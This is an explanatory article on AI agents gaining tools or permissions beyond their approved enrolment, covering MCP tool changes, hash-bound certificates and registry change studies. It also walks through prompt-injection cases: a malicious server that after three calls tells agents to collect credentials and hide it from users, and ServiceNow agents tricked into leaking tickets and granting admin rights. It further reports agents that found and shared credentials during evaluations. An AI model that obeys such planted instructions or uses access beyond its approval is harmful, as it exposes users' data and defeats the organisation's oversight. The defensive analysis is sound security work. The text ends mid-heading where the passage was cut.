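# Capability escalation in AI agents and the cryptographic binding of enrolment

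## What does it mean for an AI agent to exceed its enrolment?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. An organisation enrols an agent by approving it with a specific model, tools and permissions, recording that approval and issuing the agent an identity. Capability escalation happens when the agent's model, tools or permissions later grow or change beyond the record without anyone's approval. The agent's login can still work, because a login identifies the agent and need not depend on what it can now do. Researchers have proposed several ways to bind the record cryptographically to the running agent, so that a changed agent loses access until someone approves it again.

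### Agents, tools and the software between them

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers surround it with ordinary software, called the orchestration layer, which gives the model descriptions of the available tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call through this software, such as a file reader, a browser or a payment service. The software watches the model's output for a request to use a tool, runs the request and adds the result to the conversation, so the model never accesses a file or payment service directly.

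Agents commonly find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that began at Anthropic. Anthropic donated it to a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they released the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

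The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview describes how an application such as Claude Code connects to one or more servers, which are programs that offer tools. The application requests a list of tools from each server, and every entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs. It then merges the lists into one registry and shows it to the model. When the model requests a tool, the application intercepts the call, routes it to the right server and returns the result.

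When these lists change, a server can notify subscribed applications, which then refresh their registries at once, even mid-conversation. Delivery of these notices is not guaranteed, so the overview also recommends regular polling. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server return different tools depending on the authorisation sent with the request. This behaviour is intended, because developers want agents to pick up new functions without a reinstall. But an organisation that approves an agent has approved only the tools listed at that time.

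### What an organisation approves

A full enrolment record would cover the model, the tools, the permissions and the person responsible. Real records can hold less. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity service for agents, an administrator can open an agent's entry to see details such as its name, description, status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs. Owners handle the technical side, while sponsors are accountable for the agent's purpose and life-cycle decisions. Microsoft's list of these details includes neither the model nor the individual tools.

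Research proposals go further. Under *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, a developer can declare the agent's name, model, registered tools and the system resources it uses, and an organisation can inspect the agent and sign a certificate for that behaviour. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ties approval to one set of technical specifications in one operating environment, so a developer who changes either has to go through certification again. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that whoever reads such a certificate has to verify both its claims and that it belongs to the agent they are dealing with. Official guidance is still being drafted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

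All such records rest on the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. Microsoft applies it by advising administrators to list an agent's permissions individually, starting with the essential ones and adding others as needed. The same service has a looser setting, "all allowed scopes", which automatically gives agents any permission that an administrator newly grants to their blueprint, the template for a group of agents.

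*AgentBound* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which each tool server has a manifest of the generic resources it may use. On the first run, specific resources replace the generic entries. For example, a server that helps an agent document a code repository gets access to a particular directory, either read-only or read-write, and a particular web address. If the agent then tries to add access to environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and the manifest has no such entry, the enforcement software aborts the run.

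### Hashes, signatures, certificates and keys

A hash function turns any input, such as a sentence or a program, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. An agent's tool manifest lists its tools with their versions, definitions and permissions. The manifest hash, which is the hash of this list, changes if any entry does.

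A digital signature depends on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Software combines the private key with a document to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly that document. A valid signature shows that the signer approved the text, but not that the text is still true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name, with a start date and an expiry date. The signer is an authority that the verifier, the party that grants access, already trusts. Browsers use certificates to identify websites, and organisations can issue them to identify agents. An ordinary certificate stays valid until it expires or the issuer revokes it, whatever its holder does.

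Certificates are not secret, so showing one proves little. The verifier therefore asks for proof of possession. It sends the agent a fresh random number, the agent signs the number with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. A thief who copied only the certificate fails this test. A bearer token, by contrast, works for anyone who holds it.

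### An agent that gains a browser

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of escalation. An organisation certifies an agent with two tools, one that generates code and one that runs unit tests (small automatic checks that a piece of code works). The agent later acquires a web browser through a plugin marketplace, so its registry holds three tools while its record still lists two. When it next asks for access to, for example, a code repository, it presents the same certificate and signs the verifier's random number with the same key. Both checks succeed because neither concerns the browser.

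The change matters even if the agent never misbehaves, because nobody reviewed an agent with the new combination of abilities. With its two original tools, it worked on material that the organisation gave it. The browser also lets it read text from strangers, some of which may contain planted instructions, and gives it a way to send source code outside the organisation.

Let *R* be the model, tools and permissions in the enrolment record, and let *C*(*t*) be those the agent has at time *t*. Capability escalation exists at *t* if *C*(*t*) includes anything that *R* does not cover and no new approval has extended *R* to cover it. An agent has not escalated if it only loses a tool, or if it gains a browser after its owner reviews the request and amends the record. Escalation can occur without an attacker or any harm. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for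 AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses a broader term, "identity drift", for agents whose capabilities evolve while their trust and authorisation levels stay the same.

Escalation is also possible without breaking any cryptography. The attacker in Zhou's model cannot forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, but can still add a tool without changing the agent's credentials.

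### Five forms of escalation

The browser is the plainest form, a new tool. Anyone who compares the registry with the record will see it.

A tool that changes but keeps its name is harder to spot. Suppose the supplier of the unit-test tool replaces its code with a version that also uploads the test files to an outside server. The list of tool names stays the same. Zhou uses the term "tool trojanization" for the hostile case, in which the code changes but the name and version number do not. A routine update can also take a tool beyond its approval without any hostile intent. Names are also weak identifiers because the Model Context Protocol specification requires a tool's name to be unique only within one server. An application connected to two servers that each offer a "search" tool therefore has to tell the tools apart by some other means, such as a prefix.

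Replacing an agent's model changes what decides how to use its tools, even though the tools stay the same. In one of Zhou's tests, an agent whose certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This still counts as escalation, because whoever approved the agent judged how one model behaves with those tools, and that judgement does not carry over to another. A provider that retrains a model but keeps its name creates the same mismatch, and nothing in the record shows it.

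Authority can also come from another agent or a user. Zhou grades credentials into four tiers, from T0, which only humans may hold, down to T3, and describes a compromised agent with T2 clearance that issues a T1 certificate to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then has more authority than its parent. A user's legitimate token can have a similar effect. Since an MCP server may tailor its tool list to the caller's authorisation, an agent that acts with an administrator's token may receive tools that it would not get with a junior employee's. This is escalation if the record did not allow the agent to act for administrators.

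The last form begins with a permitted call. The agent reads a configuration file and finds a cloud password in it, or uses an approved tool to open an account and receives the login. Its model, its tools and their code are all still as approved, but the agent can now reach a system that is not in the record. Biometric Update reports that during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and shared access information with one another. Zhou's twelve attack scenarios do not include this form.

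### Misuse and added skill

An agent can do serious damage without exceeding its enrolment. Suppose the coding agent, still with its two original tools, reads a file in which an attacker has hidden instructions and then writes a back door into the company's software. Its capability set has not changed. Zhou covers attacks of this kind and cites a dataset, Nemotron-AIQ, in which attacks using planted content succeeded in every undefended trial. Zhou's system makes such an attack traceable afterwards but does not block it as it happens.

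Misuse and escalation are harder to tell apart when a tool runs code. Zhou separates bounded tools, such as a web search or a file reader, from unbounded ones such as a command shell, where knowing that the agent has the tool does not predict what it will do with it. In the running example, the tool that runs unit tests also runs code, so on a machine with an open internet connection the agent could fetch web pages through a "test" before it ever acquired a browser. If the record permitted that connection or didn't mention it, the agent stayed within its approval and the enrolment was careless. If the record confined the tests to an isolated machine and someone later opened the connection, the agent has escalated. The difference depends entirely on how finely the record describes permissions, which is a good reason to use exact entries like those in *AgentBound*.

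An agent can become more skilled without exceeding its enrolment. AI researchers often use "capability" for how well a model performs, for instance at mathematics or programming, but an agent's capability set consists of its model, tools and permissions. An agent that becomes a better programmer because its users write clearer instructions, or because it keeps notes on past mistakes, may well be more dangerous than it was at enrolment, but it has gained no model, tool or permission that is missing from its enrolment record. An agent given a new model does count as escalated, even if the new model is worse.

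### What is possible and what is chosen

Before each step, the orchestration layer joins the tool definitions and the conversation into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. The model therefore receives a line that describes a browser and a line in which a user asks for a web page in the same form. Zhou argues that this has misled the designers of security systems, because the two lines have quite different effects outside the model.

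Suppose a user asks the coding agent to look up documentation online before the agent has a browser. The model may respond with a request for a browser, but the registry has no such tool, so the orchestration layer has nowhere to send the request. Rewording the message will not help. Once the browser is in the registry, the agent opens the page in response to the same message. The agent chooses its actions based on the conversation, but only from those its tool definitions make possible.

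Zhou calls this division the capability-context separation. Capability covers the model's identity, tool definitions and permissions. Zhou assumes that these change infrequently, which only measurement of live tools can settle. Any change to them, Zhou argues, should invalidate the agent's credentials until a person or organisation reauthorises the agent. Context includes the conversation history and the user's instructions. It changes with every interaction, so nobody could approve each change, and Zhou instead asks for tamper-evident records that can be checked later. According to Zhou, existing frameworks treat a new tool the same way as a new message and so miss the new tool. Zhou's remedy is a capability-bound certificate, which contains the manifest hash.

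*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes an architecture in which software selects what the model reads, but warns that an agent can still use a well-built context for an unauthorised action. The architecture therefore keeps policy enforcement and runtime limits as separate duties.

The separation works well for the browser and less well elsewhere. A tool's description is part of its definition, but the model also reads it, so a supplier can reword it to make the model choose the tool more often without changing what the tool does. With a tool that runs code, what the agent can do in practice depends partly on the conversation. Credentials that arrive in a tool's result fit the separation worst. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers that need to keep state between calls, such as a shopping basket, should return an identifier that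 the model passes back later. On a server without authentication, that identifier is necessarily a bearer token. It is part of the conversation, which Zhou classes as context, yet it determines what the agent can access, and software that monitors only the tool registry will not detect it.

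## How do agents come to hold tools or permissions that nobody approved?

In the best-documented cases, someone had approved the tools or agents involved. A developer approved a tool server, a reviewer looked over two harmless text tools, or an administrator switched on two agents one at a time. The approval then stayed in force after the tool had changed, or one agent used authority that its approver had never considered. Researchers demonstrated two of the three cases below in their own tests and found the third in a live campaign. They name no victims, so the cases help explain how agents come to hold unapproved tools or permissions but give little evidence of how much damage this has done.

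### An approval stored under a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers for the agent. Each entry has a name, a command that the editor runs to start the server, and the command's arguments. Teams often keep this file in a shared code repository, so one member's change reaches everyone else with the next update. Cursor asked the user whether to allow each new entry it found.

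Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that the code editor Cursor stored a user's approval of a command under the name of its configuration entry. On later runs Cursor checked only the name, so someone with write access to the repository could replace the command and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. In the researchers' demonstration, the new command opened remote access to the victim's machine each time the victim opened the project.

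MITRE's catalogue entry, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. According to Tenable, a security company, nobody exploited the flaw before Cursor learned of it. Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an MCP server entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt. The changed entry does nothing until the user accepts it.

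So the fix tied approval to the exact text of the entry. Users must therefore approve even edits that make no difference, and people who see many such prompts may stop reading them. A larger problem is that the entry describes how to start or reach a server, not the tools the server offers. For a server on the internet, the entry may contain little more than a web address. Whoever runs that server can change every tool on it without changing the entry.

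### What the protocol asks of client software

When an MCP server announces that its tools have changed, the protocol calls for the client, the software that connects the agent to the server, to refresh its list but not to ask the user again. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) built a malicious test server, connected it to a client made with the official software kit, and tried eight ways of getting an attacker's text to an agent. These used tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages, and a definition that changes after approval.

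All eight techniques Rashidi tested put text into the part of the message that clients pass to the model. Four got past a simple keyword filter, and one would have been invisible to a human reviewer. The protocol did not force a new approval for any of them. The results were the same on three Python server libraries, two of which belong to the same official kit.

The "none of eight" result is weaker than it sounds, because only one technique alters a definition after approval, and the others gave the protocol nothing to re-approve. That one example is still enough to show that the protocol doesn't require a new approval. But Rashidi tested a reference client with simplified defences and no language model, and describes the results as a lower bound on what a minimally defended client misses, not an audit of any product.

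The invisible technique affects any scheme based on hashes. If the definition a user approved contains text that the approval window did not display, the client's stored hash covers the hidden text too, and the client will go on accepting it as approved. Rashidi therefore recommends that clients store a hash of each approved definition and ask for approval again when it changes, and that the approval window show or reject every character the model will receive.

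*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the lack of any built-in way to verify that a tool has not changed since the user authorised it. Products seem to do little to make up for this. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that five of seven clients did not check the tool descriptions that servers sent them. Some clients, including Cline and Claude's command-line program, display the descriptions during setup, but users see less of this information once the agent is working.

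Microsoft (2026) describes what such a change could do inside a company. A finance team connects an agent to its vendor records, its email and an outside service that checks bank details. The service's owner on the team approves it without a separate security review. A later update to the service changes the tool's description to include an instruction to attach a summary of unpaid invoices to each request. If the configuration does not require new approval for a changed description, the agent starts following the instruction at once. Each step passes its own check, because the analyst using the agent may read the invoices and the service is already on the company's list of allowed destinations.

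Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and identifies no affected organisation. It advises reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions, enabling only the tools an agent needs, and taking other measures such as giving each agent a separate identity in Entra Agent ID.

### A server that changed after three calls

In August 2026 the security company Pillar Security found a server built to change in this way. Fogel (2026) describes the campaign in *Deadbugz*. The server was named productivity-suite and offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. It counted each connected client's tool calls, and after three calls it returned different text about its tools. The new text told the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and similar files, and to hide this from the user. Fogel saw the altered text by sending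 harmless requests to the live server, and found the same logic in its public source code.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposals to change someone else's code. One GitHub account submitted 23 in 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen would have added the server's web address to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden local file, and two were directory or listing submissions. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open and none had been merged. This is good evidence that the pull requests failed to spread the server, though someone could have installed it another way.

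A project that accepted the proposal would have approved a web address and two text tools. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen both work normally. The server's answers changed, but its program did not have to, because its author had written the malicious text into it from the start. The address would also have stayed the same, so a check like Cursor's repaired one would have found nothing.

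### Would re-hashing the tool definitions have caught Deadbugz?

A hash comparison would have detected the change if it took place on the agent's own connection and before the new text reached the model. The stored hash is *h*₀ = SHA-256(*D*₀), where *D*₀ is the full tool definitions at the time of approval. Whenever the client fetches the list again, it computes SHA-256(*D*) for the definitions it receives and rejects them if the result differs from *h*₀. After the third call, *D* contains the new instructions, so the hashes no longer match. Fogel recommends a comparison of this kind but did not run one, so this conclusion is inferred from the change Fogel documented and from how hash functions work.

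The location of the comparison matters because the server counted calls separately for each client. A security team might run a scanner that connects to every approved server once an hour, lists the tools and compares the hashes. Because the scanner makes no tool calls, it would never reach the threshold. It would receive the harmless definitions each time and report no change, even while an agent on another connection was receiving the malicious ones. The client, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, must therefore check the definitions that the agent itself receives.

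An agent can easily make three calls within one conversation, so a check at login or once a day would come too late. The approver must also hash the original text before the switch. If they tested the server with several calls before storing the hash, they would record the malicious text as approved, although the test would have given them a chance to read it.

The hash must also cover more than the list of tools. After the third call, the server changed the prompts it returned as well. Prompts are message templates that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools. If a client fetched a prompt at that point without refreshing its tool list, the agent would receive the malicious instructions while the hash of the tool list still matched. Comparing everything the server sends for the model to read would avoid this.

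A hash of tool definitions cannot detect a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same. Fogel mentions a counterfeit email package that gained users in 2025 before an update made it secretly copy outgoing messages. An update like this can be made without changing the description.

### Whether a person sees the call

Even if no software compares the definitions, a user who must approve each tool call might notice that a text formatter has led the agent to open a file of passwords. To measure how often users get that chance, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default settings of 41 popular open-source programs that connect models to MCP servers, comprising 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. Seven programs ask the user before ordinary calls. Another 32 have no approval step, including all 16 kits, although 12 of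 the kits let developers add one. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, decides whether to ask based on labels that the server attaches to its tools, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model.

The MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't enforce this. Some server developers skip confirmation because they expect the application to ask, while many applications leave it to the server or to the developer who installs them. Yao and colleagues paired the applications with 269 tools that can delete data, send messages, spend money or run commands. In 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings didn't require a person to approve the call. The figure falls to 47.5% when they also count seven closed-source products, such as Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from the documentation.

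Without an approval prompt, the model's judgement is the last barrier. In live tests by Yao and colleagues, the output of a tool that lists notes included a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four low-cost models carried out the deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and a fifth never did. Stronger models may resist better, but the team tested none in this experiment.

They calculate that the unapproved share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. But users would be interrupted more often. Among tools that looked risky but turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. They also assume that the server is honest. The server supplies the labels, so an operator who rewrites a tool's description after approval can rewrite its label too. An application that relies on labels therefore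 has to check them, as well as the descriptions, against the approved version.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also exceed its approval without any change to its tools, by using authority that belongs to someone else. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

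Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in its home directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write to that directory.

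The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, for an unrelated purpose, and it used that right to carry out the user's request. In Hardy's explanation, the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy also asks when the code became wrong. The part that wrote debugging output was correct when written and nobody edited it afterwards, but it became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

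Tymshare first added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer a design in which users pass the program an unforgeable reference to a file instead of the file's name. The reference identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. A user without access to the billing file has no such reference to pass, so the compiler never receives a request it could act on. Hardy calls these references "capabilities", a narrower meaning than the word has in "capability set".

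Language-model agents are especially vulnerable to this problem because they read emails, tickets and web pages written by many people, but act with the permissions of whoever deployed or started them. Nothing in the text that reaches the model reliably shows who authorized each request.

### Agents that call on other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to track IT faults and other internal requests. Its Now Assist platform includes AI agents that can find one another and share a task that one can't complete alone. AppOmni, a security company, found that three default settings together allow this: the available language models support agent discovery, agents published to the same channel join the same team automatically, and each new agent is visible to its team. By default, agents act with the privileges of the user who started the interaction.

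Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, ran tests with two standard ServiceNow agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing planted instructions. When the administrator asked the first agent to process that ticket, it brought in the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave an account the administrator role and sent data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against planted instructions was on throughout.

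The organisation in this test had approved each agent for its own job, and neither agent's model or tools changed. The access check did not stop the copying because it covered only the administrator's permissions, and the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. The check had no information about who had written the request. The case has the same structure as Hardy's compiler, with the administrator's privileges in place of the compiler's extra permission.

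ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". There was no patch, so any fix depends on each customer's settings. AppOmni advises customers to run powerful tools in supervised mode, so that a person approves each action, and to divide agents into small teams by task. Supervision helps only if the administrator notices that an action is unrelated to the original request. Separate teams limit the trick to the actions that one team can perform, but do not prevent it.

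Neither agent's manifest hash would have changed during the test. The relevant change came earlier, when the second agent joined the team. From then on, the categorising agent could get records altered, although nobody had reopened its approval. This counts as capability escalation if the categorising agent's record did not allow it to pass on such work. An organisation could detect the change by listing in each agent's record the other agents it can call, and by starting a review whenever an agent joins the team.

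The same weakness can affect a single agent. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them limit which tools an agent has, but none, by default, checks the values in a call against a policy before the call runs. An agent allowed to issue refunds can therefore send one to any account, within any broader limits the payment key sets.

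Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a mock payment system. A prepared request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an unknown account stood in for the output of a compromised model, and LangChain's standard code carried it out. A separate check refused the same request after comparing the account with a list the operator had written in advance. The test shows what the framework does with a bad call but not how often models make one. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls at an average rate of 60% and flagship models at 19%. Rates varied widely between models, and the benchmark gives no confidence interval for the comparison.

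If an enrolment record lists the tool for updating payout accounts but not the accounts the tool may use, the record would permit the redirected payouts. Comparing the agent with its record would then find no escalation.

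## How often do an agent's tools change after approval?

An organisation that gives an agent ten tools from public MCP servers, and lets those servers update freely, can expect two to six of the tools to change within a year, as a rough estimate from studies published in 2026. Their headline figures range from 8.6% to 54.6% because the studies counted different things, over different periods, in different groups of servers. Most of the changes are ordinary maintenance, and none of the figures measures attacks.

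### What the public registry records

Many public servers have an entry in the official MCP registry, a catalogue where anyone can publish a server. An entry gives a version number, a short description, and either a software package to install or the web address (the remote endpoint) where the server runs. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers cannot edit a released version, so any change needs a new version and the old one remains for comparison. The registry is still in preview, and its maintainers warn that they may reset the data.

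This history lets researchers measure change, but it leaves out the tools. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in August 2026. None held a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. Each entry describes the whole server in a single line, which the registry limits to 100 characters (Bharti, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, 2026).

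A hosted server's tools can change without the change appearing in the registry. When the supplier of an installable server releases a new package, its registry entry may get a new version number, but the entry doesn't show which tools changed.

### How many servers change their entries

Kraishan's census covers 21,643 servers. Only 8,900 had published more than one version and so could show a change. Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote endpoint in each version with those in the next. Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these between September 2025 and August 2026.

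According to Kraishan, 40.6% of the servers had changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. This includes some very mild changes, because any rewording of a description counts, even a corrected typo. Of the roughly 3,600 servers that changed silently, 3,242 had reworded descriptions.

In 370 cases (4.2%), a server kept its name but its remote endpoint moved to a different host, which is potentially more serious. An application that looks up the server by name would then send its requests to the new host, and the protocol has no way to notify users of the move. Kraishan expects most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The rate among hosted servers is probably higher than 4.2%, because many of the 8,900 servers run only on the user's own machine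 and have no remote endpoint to move.

Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, 89 days in which 19,099 servers appeared. Bharti detected edits by hashing every entry in each snapshot, with a separate hash for the description. Three quarters of the servers had entries that never changed, and the 5% with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total. The description changed for only 8.6% of servers in Bharti's data, as Afsar notes in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026).

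Kraishan's equivalent figure is 36.4%, but much of the gap arises because it excludes servers with only one version, which cannot have changed their entries. The 3,242 reworded descriptions amount to 15.0% of all 21,643 servers. Kraishan's data also covers up to eleven months instead of 89 days. Bharti's snapshots were hours or sometimes more than a day apart, so they can miss a correction made soon after the first release. Such corrections are common. Among the servers that changed in Kraishan's data, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

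Kraishan infers that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, but that holds only for people who install a server on the day it appears. Bharti followed 5,594 new servers for ten weeks, and changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth. An organisation that waits a few weeks before approving a new server should therefore have fewer changes to review.

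### Do servers that change have more security flaws?

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a server that accepts network connections without a login. Among the 6,699 of these servers that had several versions, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of at least one high-severity finding.

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Suppose 8 in 100 servers without silent changes had a high-severity finding, which is odds of 8 to 92. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 2.96 gives about 24 to 92, so about 20 in 100 servers with silent changes would have such a finding. Their risk would be about two and a half times as high, rather than three times.

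A finding is only a pattern match, so Kraishan checked 294 by hand and found that 165 were real, a precision of 0.56. The sample contained 42 findings from each of seven classes, however common the class was, so 0.56 is not the precision of the whole scan. Precision ranged from 0.17 for command injection to 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version. The most common class, network access without a login, scored 0.71. Weighting each class by the number of servers it affected gives an overall precision of about 0.68. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share of scanned servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

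The odds ratio uses the uncorrected findings and does not adjust for code size. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found that larger projects are much more likely to trigger the scanner. Larger projects may also publish more changes, so size could explain part of the link. Kraishan suggests that immature development practices lead to both frequent changes and weaknesses. The ratio is a reason to review frequently changing servers first, but it does not show that the changes made them less safe.

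### Changes to the tools themselves

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how tools changed across 9,273 releases of 515 servers on npm, the main site for distributing JavaScript packages. The releases, an average of 18 per server, contained 6,436 different tools. By the latest releases, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. This total excludes added tools, which were one of the two most common changes on npm, along with reworded tool descriptions.

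The figure is probably too high because of how Liu and colleagues chose their servers. They began with 1,461 packages and dropped those they could not run. When Afsar drew 400 npm servers from the registry at random, 37.5% never started. A server that nobody maintains is unlikely to change its tools, so leaving such servers out raises the average.

Even harmless edits can change what an agent does. Liu and colleagues used a language model to make realistic changes to 123 servers, and tested agents on the same tasks before and after. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average task-completion score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of ten. In one task, the new description of a train-ticket tool mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and searched for trains between two particular stations. Before the edit, it had searched whole cities.

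*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026. It found 907 new tools and 2,004 changes to the definitions of existing ones, 807 of which affected only a description or title. Official reference servers had 109 definition changes across 337 pairs of successive releases, while popular third-party servers had 1,895 across 228 pairs. Part of that gap may come from third-party servers having more tools.

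Some maintenance updates also give an agent more power. Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an option to choose which shell interprets them. All old calls kept working, but a company rule written for one shell may not restrict the same command in another. Ameur and colleagues examined 580 tool-input changes that left old calls valid. At least 76 of them added or widened an input that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

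### What the three headline figures count

Kraishan's 51.1% and Liu and colleagues' 54.6% are close only by coincidence, because Kraishan counted servers and Liu and colleagues counted tools.

| Study | Population | Period | What counts as a change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | Description, package or endpoint in the server's entry | 51.1% |
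| Bharti | 19,099 registry servers | Up to 89 days | Description in the server's entry | 8.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Initial tools of 515 working npm servers | Whole release history, without dates | Tool modified or withdrawn | 54.6% |

None of these studies assessed the intent behind a change, but most of the changes were surely ordinary maintenance, such as reworded descriptions, new options and moves between hosting companies. Kraishan's scanner looked for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none in the 14,353 servers, though its patterns would miss disguised ones. Registry records also would not show changes like those in the Deadbugz campaign, where the server changed its text only after three calls.

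### Ten tools over a year

Suppose that an agent always uses the latest versions of ten tools from ten different public servers, and that these servers change as often as the ones in the studies.

In Bharti's data, 19.1% of servers followed for 89 days had changed something in their registry entry. The entry includes the version number, so this roughly measures new releases, though not every release changes a tool. If no other servers changed for the rest of the year, the yearly share would stay at about two in ten. If the remaining servers kept changing at the same rate, it would reach 1 − (1 − 0.191)^(365/89) ≈ 0.58, or about six in ten.

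The true figure probably lies in between, because a small group of servers makes most of the changes. In Bharti's data, only 12% of entries changed within 30 days, although the daily rate, if constant, implied that 36% would. The 89-day figure also depends on the few thousand servers that were in the registry early on, and Bharti treats it as a weak trend.

If the release histories in Liu and colleagues' study average one year, their figure implies that 5.5 of every ten tools change in a year, with about three modified and two withdrawn. They give no dates, but MCP appeared only in late 2024, so no history can be much longer than a year and a half. If the average is shorter than a year, the yearly rate is higher. Their servers are probably more active than most, which would make the estimate too high for a typical server.

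An agent that relies on popular, frequently updated servers is likely to be near the top of the range of two to six, and one that uses rarely updated servers near the bottom or below it. The range leaves out new tools, which are common. Among 861 servers whose descriptions state how many tools they have, Bharti recorded 248 increases and 17 decreases in that number.

The ten tools may also come from one or two servers, since the median running server in Afsar's sample offered eight. This leaves the expected number of changes about the same, but makes them more likely to arrive together. One mobile-automation server in Ameur and colleagues' sample added two inputs to each of 37 tools. An operator who relies on one server might see no changes all year, or changes to all ten tools in one update.

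An organisation can avoid most surprise changes by fixing the version of each installable package, because it then decides when to update. However, *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 tools changed their responses within eleven weeks even though their versions were fixed. Hosted servers have no package whose version an organisation can fix.

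## Why does a signed record not prove what the running agent can do?

A signature on an enrolment record shows that a particular authority approved a particular text. To conclude that the agent requesting access has only the tools listed there, a verifier must also establish that this agent is the one the record names, that its current tools match the list, and that whatever reported those tools did so correctly. Each of these needs its own check, separate from verifying the signature.

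The coding agent that gained a browser is a good test of all four.

### From the issuer to the record

In Zhou's design, a central authority certifies people and organisations, and they certify agents. The verifier first checks every signature back to an authority it already trusts.

The coding agent still passes the check after gaining a browser because nobody edited its signed record. Adding the browser to the record would invalidate the signature. The issuer could revoke the record, but only after learning about the browser, and the plugin marketplace had no reason to tell the issuer. The check also depends on Zhou's assumption that an attacker cannot compromise the people, organisations and authorities that issue certificates. An attacker who compromised them could get a valid signature on any list of tools.

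### From the record to the key holder

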